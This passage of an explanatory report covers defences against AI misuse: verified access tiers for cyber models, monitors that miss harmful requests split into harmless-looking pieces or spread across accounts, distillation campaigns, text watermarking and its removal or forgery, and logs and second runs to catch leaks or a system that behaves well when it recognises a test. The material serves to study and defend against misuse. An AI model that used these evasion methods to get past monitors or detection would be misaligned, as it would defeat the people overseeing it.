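An accurate answer can do harm because of who receives it or what they combine it with. Suppose a language model explains that a flaw in a hospital's booking system lets one patient open another's file. The hospital's programmer needs this explanation to fix the flaw, but a thief could use it to steal records. Such an answer is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful purposes.

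### Why the answer doesn't show who is asking

If the programmer and the thief ask in the same words, the model's answers to them have the same probability distribution, so a monitor that reads only the answers can't do better than chance at telling them apart. Attackers have a good reason to ask as a programmer would, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests. The misuse OpenAI found generally involved "otherwise innocuous requests", and the attackers probably used the results to do harm elsewhere.

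A provider that can't tell the two users apart has to answer both or refuse both. Suppose one in 100 people who ask is an attacker, the answer is worth £100 to each honest user, and each attacker would do £5,000 of damage with it. Answering 100 people brings £9,900 of benefit and £5,000 of damage, so the provider should answer. If each attacker would do £50,000 of damage, the provider should refuse, but the 99 honest users lose £9,900 of benefit and some of the flaws they would have fixed stay open. Refusing prevents less damage if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere.

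Some providers block whole subjects. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions that the filters on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, are meant to block any query in the highest-risk domains. Such a filter works without an assessment of the user's intent, but it also blocks defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) acknowledges that the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help attackers, and argues for getting advanced AI to defenders first.

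### Wider access for verified users

An identity check can reduce the share of attackers among users before anyone reads an answer. If one verified user in 10,000 is an attacker, answering 10,000 verified users brings £999,900 of benefit and £50,000 of damage, so the provider should answer even in the more dangerous case.

OpenAI started a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added more levels of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. As of November 2026, OpenAI calls it Daybreak Access and offers two levels above the standard one.

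| Level | Who can apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking fixes |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on more models, specialised cybersecurity models, and permission for authorised attack testing |

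The most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI would at first offer it to only a few customers because of concerns that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must also pass a government ID check and further identity checks run by the verification company Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the condition of the user's device. Users need a physical security key to sign in, which makes it much harder for someone else to take over a verified account. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the models.

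### What identity doesn't show

These checks establish who holds the account, but OpenAI's rules depend on what that person does and why. Its policy prohibits dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond what the permission covers. A government ID doesn't show what someone intends or has permission to do. A security consultant with a clean record may test a system without the owner's permission, and an employee of an approved company may pass an answer to a friend.

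Permission is easier to check than intent, because the system's owner can confirm it. OpenAI lets approved users test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and bars them from sharing their access with their own customers or other outsiders. Its contract terms also make most OpenAI customers pay for third-party claims if someone breaks the rules using their approved credentials. This gives customers a reason to supervise their staff, but it doesn't help OpenAI identify which answers the staff misused.

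Verification also excludes legitimate users. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red, so GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them, however good their reasons. People who lack an accepted ID or can't afford a paid plan can't get Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The subsidy doesn't solve the problem for independent researchers, who are excluded because they don't have an organisation.

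Easier checks would let in more impostors. Anthropic tightened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most, but students and small companies rely on them too.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Suppose a bank's four-digit code is 4831. Someone picks a random number from 0 to 9999, say 7215, and puts it in one message. A second message contains 7616, chosen so that the last four digits of the sum are 4831. Each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9999, whatever the code is, so a monitor that reads only one message gets no information about the code. Anyone who has both messages and knows to add the numbers can recover it.

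Parts of a forbidden text can also be useful and harmless on their own. Glukhov and colleagues describe users who ask for permitted parts in separate conversations and then assemble them into the forbidden whole. Because each part is permitted, even a perfect filter that checks each answer separately would release them all. The user must already know how to combine the parts, or learn it from the model, so the method is less useful to someone with no expertise.

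The researchers also prove a result about answers that the recipient combines with a secret code. They assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded, if the recipient can decode it, and that the model can apply any encoding a user describes. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A provider that doesn't know which codes the user holds can't rule out that the permitted text is the forbidden one in code, so it would have to forbid both. The same argument applies to every text, so the provider must forbid everything or nothing.

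This is a worst-case result. A weather report could be an encoded secret, but it almost never is. A provider that sees the user's request may also notice instructions for encoding the reply. A provider could also restrict a model to a list of approved inputs and outputs, but this would make the model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time.

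### When each piece looks ordinary to a monitor

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested monitors on teams of AI agents. In the main test, the pieces of a malicious program were spread over three ordinary-looking parts of a report, and a final agent assembled and ran the program. With no defence, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, and every time with two larger Qwen models.

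Splitting alone did not defeat the monitors. A detector supplied with AgentDojo, a public test for attacks on AI agents, read one piece at a time. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 when the pieces contained suspicious traces, but fell to about 0.50, no better than chance, when each piece looked harmless in itself. A stronger detector can't help when the pieces have the same distribution as ordinary traffic, because of the inequality that limits any monitor of a single output.

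Joining the pieces into one longer text didn't help either, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.50. A monitor that checked whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object reached an AUROC of 1.000. In a separate test, a monitor trained only on harmless traffic looked for the structure of computer code in the assembled text and reached an average AUROC of 0.874.

That second monitor's AUROC fell to 0.090 when the harmless traffic included real programs, because those programs looked more like code than the disguised attack did. It scored 0.406 on harmful instructions in plain language, which contain no code.

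Hu and Wang then measured how many of 50 attacks each monitor could block while flagging 5% of harmless traffic.

| What the monitor examined | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 0 of 50 |
| All the pieces, still disguised | 0 of 50 |
| All the pieces, after trying standard decoders | 0 of 50 |
| All the pieces, with a language model guessing how to reconstruct them | 6 of 50 |
| The full record, read by the AgentDojo detector | 10 of 50 |
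| The assembled program, decoded | 50 of 50 |

The language model blocked six attacks, a small improvement on the two or three that random flagging would have blocked. The monitor that blocked all 50 had been told which family of encodings the attacker used. A company wouldn't normally know this, and Hu and Wang present the result as an upper limit on what a monitor could achieve, not a defence ready for use. The information was in the full record, but the other monitors couldn't interpret most of it.

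Good benchmark scores can hide this problem. On R-Judge, another test of monitors for AI agents, a classifier that used only the length of each record had an AUROC of 0.940. Its AUROC fell to chance when the harmful and harmless records had the same length.

### Pooling evidence across accounts

A user can also spread a task over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets, dividing the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security. Anthropic later identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

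Weak evidence from many transcripts can add up. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an attacker's transcripts and 5% of an innocent user's. Its balanced accuracy on one transcript is 52.5%. A group of 100 transcripts will average 10 flags if all of them belong to the attack and 5 if none do. If the flags are independent, a rule that reports any group with at least eight flags catches 79% of attacks and passes 87% of innocent groups, for a balanced accuracy of 83%.

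It is hard to know which transcripts belong together. If only 10 of the 100 come from the attacker and the rest from innocent users, the expected number of flags is 5.5, nearly the same as for an innocent group.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that forms these groups as requests arrive:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software converts the request into an embedding and places it with similar earlier requests from any account.
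3. If the request is suspicious in itself, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads it alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that judged each conversation separately. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

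| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Pooling helped less than the example with 100 transcripts might suggest. The separate monitor had many chances to catch each attack, since it needed only one suspicious request to do so. Both monitors did worse when harmless conversations were more common, and in real traffic harmless conversations would probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one.

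Six testers who knew exactly how the pooled monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to talk the model out of its safeguards, because they reused similar wording after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise each task can still hide evidence. A company also can't pool transcripts it doesn't have, such as those from another provider's model.

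### Distillation campaigns

Distillation is legitimate when a company does it with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to help build another. A single good answer doesn't show whether its use is systematic or authorised.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In one typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic received variations of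 it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The accounts Anthropic links to DeepSeek had synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. For Moonshot, it matched request data to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts it links to MiniMax redirected nearly half of their traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

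Anthropic's announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

OpenAI gave less evidence for a similar accusation. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern on 24 and 25 July 2026. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more for security reasons.

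The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over those two days, while the accounts in Anthropic's case averaged nearly 700 exchanges. A limit on each account's usage might slow the campaign in Anthropic's case but would hardly affect one that sends four prompts per user.

Providers can also make each answer less useful for distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats this as a separate task from investigating campaigns. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that users see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Withholding that reasoning reduces what a copier can learn, even if OpenAI hasn't identified the copier, but it also prevents honest users from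 reading the reasoning.

### Innocent users in a suspicious group

Innocent people can also behave alike, and an automated system could mistake them for a distillation campaign. For example, 200 students on a course might paste the same assignment into a chatbot on the same evening. Their prompts would be nearly identical, they would share a network, and the university may pay for all their accounts.

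*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes a way to reduce such mistakes. The provider first measures whether total activity in each period is abnormal, without looking at which accounts took part. It then checks whether the same accounts repeatedly appear in the abnormal periods. An unusual total doesn't prove coordination, and an account that appears often isn't suspicious for that reason alone. The method needs a good record of normal activity, and a provider without one shouldn't draw a conclusion. The students would cause one abnormal evening, but they wouldn't appear together in later ones unless the course set similar work every week.

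How much harm a mistake does depends on what the provider does next. In Brown and colleagues' test, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations (1.47%) had a request refused. A ban does more damage than a refusal. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, removing whole networks at once. If 1% of 10,000 banned accounts were innocent, 100 people would lose their access. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Closing those accounts would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with distillation.

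Pooling also reduces privacy, because the provider has to compare conversations from people nobody suspects. Brown and colleagues' monitor processes every request and keeps suspicious ones to compare with later requests from other accounts. A provider could limit this by deleting requests sooner, but it would then miss attacks spread over a longer period. The data that let Anthropic trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek could also identify other users.

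Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing them may expose a campaign that uses several companies' models, but if a sign is wrong, several companies may block the same innocent user.

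## What do watermarks and signed records of origin add?

Suppose a student submits an essay for a course that forbids AI writing. The essay is honest work if the student wrote it and cheating if a language model did, but the teacher can only guess from the style which is true. An AI developer can provide better evidence by putting a watermark into the text as the model writes it, or by attaching a signed record of its origin to the file.

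### Detectors that judge by style

Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell detectors that they have trained on examples of human and AI text. These detectors are now very good at recognising text that a model wrote from scratch. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 24 public datasets. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. (One of the researchers works at Pangram.)

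The bound on single outputs implies that the total variation distance between the human and AI texts in these datasets is about 0.97 or more. So better models have not yet made AI text undetectable, at least when nobody has edited or disguised it.

Detectors do worse when a model rewrites something a person wrote. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human. The share it missed also depended strongly on which version of a language model did the rewriting.

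False accusations become more common when a school treats uncertain verdicts as proof. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before the release of ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted verdicts that GPTZero rated as less certain. Vendors' headline figures can leave out this difference. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites GPTZero's claim of 99.76% accuracy with 0.08% false positives.

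Early detectors wrongly flagged some groups' writing as AI-written far more often than others'. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren accurately. Many of the detectors relied on predictable wording, which is more common among writers with a smaller vocabulary. Pangram's zero false positives in the 2026 test suggest that the problem has shrunk, since any group with many documents in that test can't have had a high error rate. The result doesn't cover groups with few documents in the test or people writing in other languages.

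Style can sometimes reveal which company's model or which person wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also correctly named the writer for 92% of stories by people it said it knew well, but for none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Most students have published little, so this method couldn't confirm that a particular student wrote an essay.

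### How a text watermark works

A watermark gives the detector something more definite to look for than style. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple version, which works as follows:

1. Before the model writes a token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to compute a pseudorandom number.
2. This number determines which part of the vocabulary is "green", for example half of it. The green list changes as the preceding tokens change.
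3. The software adds a small amount, δ, to the score of every green token, then draws a token in the usual way.
4. To check a text later, someone with the key recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it.

If the green tokens have a combined probability of 50%, a δ of 0.62 raises it to 65%, and a δ of 2 raises it to 88%. The model can still produce any token.

In a text written without the key, each token is green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test score for a text of T tokens, of which g are green:

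z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose an essay has 200 words, each a single token, half of the vocabulary is green, and 130 of the words are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. If each word were green independently with probability one half, about one in 75,000 essays would have 130 or more green words.

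A short text provides much weaker evidence. A 40-word answer with 26 green words also has a green share of 65%, but chance alone produces at least 26 green words about 4% of the time.

Watermarks also need text where the model can choose between words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica". If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9% and it isn't green, a δ of 2 only lowers that to 99.3%. Proofs, factual answers and computer code contain many such positions, so they give a detector less evidence of a watermark.

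### Undetectable watermarks

The green-list method changes the model's output distribution, so someone without the key could detect the watermark by sending the same prompt thousands of times and noticing that certain words follow others too often. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows how to avoid this. It defines a watermark as undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original without the key, even after the tester has chosen and sent many prompts.

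Their method writes each token in binary, so the model chooses one bit at a time. As in ordinary sampling, the software takes a number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability for a 1. The watermarking software picks u at random until the reply's opening is very unlikely to occur in any other reply. It then computes every later u from the key and that opening. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from random ones, assuming that one-way functions exist.

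For each bit, a detector with the key recomputes u and adds ln(1/u) to the score if the bit is 1, or ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In unrelated text, the score averages 1 per bit. In watermarked text, 1s occur where u is low and 0s where it is high, which raises the average. For bits that were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average is 1.69.

An undetectable watermark is steganography with a very short message: that a particular model wrote the text. The watermark also can't noticeably lower the text's quality, because a noticeable drop would make it detectable.

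### Watermarks in use

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses each token by tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, scores each using the key and the preceding tokens, and lets the higher score win each match. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the software draws two candidates. If "overcast" has the higher score, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. In other contexts "grey" has the higher score, so neither word becomes more common overall.

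Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on live Gemini users by watermarking some replies and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unwatermarked replies. The test covered nearly 20 million replies and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that users didn't notice a loss of quality, but the test didn't measure how well the watermark survives editing.

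OpenAI released its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports OpenAI's test results at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught about 95% of 400-token psychology passages and about 80% of 200-token ones. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

Detection also varies by language. In OpenAI's tests on the 24 official EU languages, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish at a 1% false positive rate, before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages with low detection rates. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) reports 91% to 95% detection at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because detection depends heavily on the length and kind of text.

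### Why false alarms depend on the key

The "once in 75,000" calculation treats each word's colour as a fresh coin toss. This is reasonable if the developer picks a new random key for each essay, but in practice the developer uses one key for everything. If that key happens to make "hand" green after "on the other", everyone who writes "on the other hand" gets a green word, and a person who uses many such phrases may be flagged repeatedly.

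*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average false positive rate can hide differences between watermark keys. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%, but a developer who picked one of those flagging keys has a rate of 10%.

The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. For textGrain, which they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average false positive rate stayed close to the advertised 1%, but some keys went well above it. Google hasn't published the details of its SynthID-Text detector, so the researchers tested the version they think Google uses, which sets its threshold from a sample of human text. That threshold is reliable only for similar text, and on Python code the false positive rate was too high with every key. Across all the text and image watermarks, the worst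 false positive rates exceeded 40%.

A stricter threshold can fix the problem with keys. Suppose the developer wants at most 0.5% of keys to have a false positive rate above 0.5%. It should then flag a text only if the chance of such a high score, averaged over keys, is at most 0.5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. If more than 0.5% of keys had a rate above 0.5%, the average would exceed that limit. In the 200-word example, this raises the number of green words needed from 117 (for a 1% threshold) to 129. More AI-written essays then go unflagged. The fix requires a test whose average false positive rate holds for any text, so it doesn't apply to the SynthID-Text detector.

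### Signed metadata

Files can also carry a signed record of where they came from. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and AI companies, camera makers and news organisations use it. The software or camera that produces a file computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. It then uses a private key to sign the hash and a note on the file's history. A certificate links the signature to the company, and anyone can check the signature without the private key.

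A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key signed the record and that the signed content hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the content is true, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. The record Anthropic attaches to a file shows that Claude made or processed it, but doesn't identify the user.

A signed record of origin is part of the file. OpenAI attaches one to PDFs that users export from its supported tools, but if a student copies a paragraph from the PDF into an essay, the record isn't copied with it. Taking a screenshot or converting the file can also remove the record. A watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words.

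Signed metadata is most useful to people who want to prove where something came from, such as a photographer whose picture someone has called fake, but it does little against people who want to hide the origin.

### Why a mark doesn't settle whether an essay is honest

Both kinds of mark show that a tool processed the content, not that someone cheated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate a human draft could end up with a marked document. Similarly, if a course allows students to use AI for translation and proofreading but not for ideas or writing, a mark alone doesn't show whether a student broke the rules.

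| How the student produced the essay | Allowed? | Likely watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it in Spanish and had Claude translate it | Yes | Yes, because Claude chose every word |
| Wrote it in English and had Claude correct the grammar | Yes | Probably too weak to detect |
| Had Claude write it | No | Yes, if it is long enough |
| Took the argument from Claude and wrote it up alone | No | No |

A perfect watermark detector would give the same result for the first and third students. To tell them apart, the teacher would need the Spanish draft or a record of what the student asked Claude to do.

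A missing mark also proves little. Suppose 40% of the essays in a class are AI-written and watermarked. Each essay is 400 tokens long, and the detector catches 92% of the watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. An essay that isn't flagged still has a 5% chance of being AI-written. If the cheating students replace a quarter of the words, detection falls to 17% and that chance rises to 36%, close to the 40% before the test. Students can also use a model that has no watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, some older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature.

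*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves, under plausible assumptions, that an attacker who can keep making small changes to a text without lowering its quality can eventually remove any watermark.

Most teachers can't run these tests. OpenAI's text detector is open only to approved institutions that study subjects such as text provenance and detection reliability. Anthropic's is in a private preview that includes educational organisations. A teacher with access would still have to query each company's detector separately. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human essays would together flag up to 10% of them.

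### How a mark can frame the wrong source

Someone can take a watermarked reply that says a medicine is safe, insert the word "not", and circulate it as the model's advice. One changed word barely affects the count, so the watermark still points to the company. The more editing a watermark survives, the easier this becomes. A malicious classmate could also have Claude reword a student's honest essay and then show the teacher the watermarked version as the student's own.

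An attacker who learns a watermark's pattern can forge it without using the model. With the green-list method, the attacker could collect many replies, work out which words follow which others unusually often, and write a new text using those words. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore judges the techniques partly by how hard their marks are to learn and forge. Forging a C2PA signature is much harder, because it requires the company's private key.

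Detectors that judge by style can also attribute text to the wrong company. In Desai and colleagues' tests, models usually misidentified text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 as Claude's.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A later regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December 2026, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that providers that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

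A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the duty. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and about 190 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed by the end of July. The code doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, believes watermarks harm quality only in very short texts.

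The law firm Reed Smith notes that the duty also excludes AI translations, although Anthropic watermarks them. Under the law, marks should be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says no current technique meets all four criteria.

California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August 2026. It requires generative AI providers with more than one million monthly visitors or users to offer a free detection tool, include a hidden disclosure in the content, and give users the option of a visible one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to detect provenance data from January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer hidden disclosures on new products from January 2028.

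The California duties cover images, video and audio but not text, according to TechInformed. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, so an essay ChatGPT writes for a student in Los Angeles normally won't carry a watermark. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide.

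## What do logs and repeated runs add?

A watermark could show that the shop's assistant wrote "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane", but not whose address it is. A log might show that one customer asked the question and the assistant opened another customer's record, in which case the reply was a leak. If no log shows whether it was a leak, an examiner can run the request again with one fact changed and see whether the reply changes too.

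### What a log has to contain

| What the log records | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the operator's instructions, and who sent it | Whether someone told the model to deceive, and who received the answer |
| Every use of a software tool, with the result | Which customer's record the assistant opened |
| The model version and settings such as the temperature | Which model an examiner has to run again |
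| The random seed | Which token the software should have drawn at each step |
| Other data the system could reach, such as the customer database | What a second run should keep the same and what it should change |

A judge without the original request can't tell whether an agent did the right thing. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested models that judge from screenshots and action logs whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The researchers swapped some of the records so that they no longer matched their requests. When Qwen 3.6 27B didn't see the request, it labelled 98.9% of the matched records successful and the same percentage of the swapped ones.

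With complete records, an investigator can repeat parts of an agent's work exactly. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) stored every message, tool call and result from agents that used a simulation program. It then rebuilt the agents' input files, reran the program and compared 5,009 of the new reports with the stored ones. Of these, 4,971 were identical, and the rest differed only in line order.

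The records also showed that wrong answers had different causes. Some agents never ran a simulation that produced the right value, some produced it but never looked at that part of the results, and some saw it but gave a different answer.

### Who should keep the log

If the system under suspicion writes its own log, the log can be false as well as the answer. The shop should therefore get its list of opened records from the database, not from the assistant.

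Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues make this separation in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, where the suspect is the server that runs the model. A different server passes messages to and from users and records each request, reply and seed. The log is append-only, meaning people can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. For example, each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering an entry breaks the chain.

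An honest log can also mislead a judge, because some entries describe what a system attempted rather than what happened. In *Don't Read the Log*, Jian Xu (2026) tested judges on 109 AI-generated videos that were meant to show an event such as drinking from a mug. In 59 of them, the event never happened. Three openly available models accepted 7% to 19% of these failures when they saw only the images, but 78% to 90% when they also saw a log that reported success. Telling the models to ignore the log only partly fixed this. The log barely affected GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, though the last two judged only some of the videos.

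Jian Xu recommends showing a judge only the evidence that can settle the question. For example, images can show whether a person drank, and a log can show whether an agent made a plan first.

### A real second run and an imagined one

Xin Xu also used the customer-data tests described earlier, in which a coin toss made leaks and correct replies identical, to measure how much extra evidence helps monitors. Xu changed the other customer's data, ran the same request again, and gave some monitors this second run. A compliant system gives the same answer both times. Other monitors received the customer's true value from the database.

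Some monitors also received a comparison rule to block the reply if the two values differed and approve it if they matched.

| What the monitor had besides the transcript | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The 50.4% comes from monitors that had to predict the result of the second run and apply the rule to that prediction. The predicted value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, while a random guess among the four possible values would match 25% of the time. The monitors usually repeated the value from the first run and then approved the reply.

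The missing fact alone was not enough, since one model that had the true value but no rule scored 49%. All six models tested with both the true value and the rule scored 100%, and a short program could make the same comparison. A second run is more useful when nobody has stored the right answer, as with sandbagging.

The method also worked on leaks from the real server bug. Monitors given a second run and the rule scored 92.6% according to the paper's main text and 91.1% according to its appendix.

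Using a second run worked less reliably for sycophancy, where that run reverses the user's stated opinion. Models averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored 50%, though it had scored in the high nineties on customer data. Two of seven monitors also lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five held steady or improved. An operator would have to test each monitor on the rule and the length of record it will handle.

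A second run could also miss a breach if the system recognised it as a test and behaved well.

### When honest runs differ

A language model that draws tokens at random may word the same honest answer differently on each run. If a monitor blocks every reply that changes between runs, it will block most of the honest ones.

The monitor can instead compare only the detail the customer asked for. Suppose the assistant leaks the address of whichever other customer is present, and the examiner picks that customer's address at random from four options for each run. The monitor misses the leak only if every run shows the same address. The chance of this is one in four with two runs and one in 64 with four. If the monitor never blocks an honest reply, its balanced accuracy is 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. Xu measured 88.4% and 99.3%.

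This works because a leaked address completely replaces the correct one. If a leak only makes some replies slightly more likely, and every reply is still possible without a leak, no finite number of runs can prove a breach, though more runs can provide stronger evidence of one.

Comparing only one detail also leaves the rest of the reply unchecked. An assistant might give the right address but also mention someone else's date of birth. Xu compared monitors that checked only the requested detail with monitors that checked everything.

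| What the monitor compared | Leaks in the requested detail caught | Leaks elsewhere caught | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested detail | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole reply | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

GPT-4o was an exception because it didn't apply the broad rule literally. It flagged only 6% of honest replies but caught only 40% of the leaks elsewhere.

A formula explains the trade-off. Let P be the chance that a leak falls in one of the details the monitor watches, and β the chance that none of those details changes innocently between two runs. If innocent changes are independent of each other, the balanced accuracy is

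1/2 + Pβ/2.

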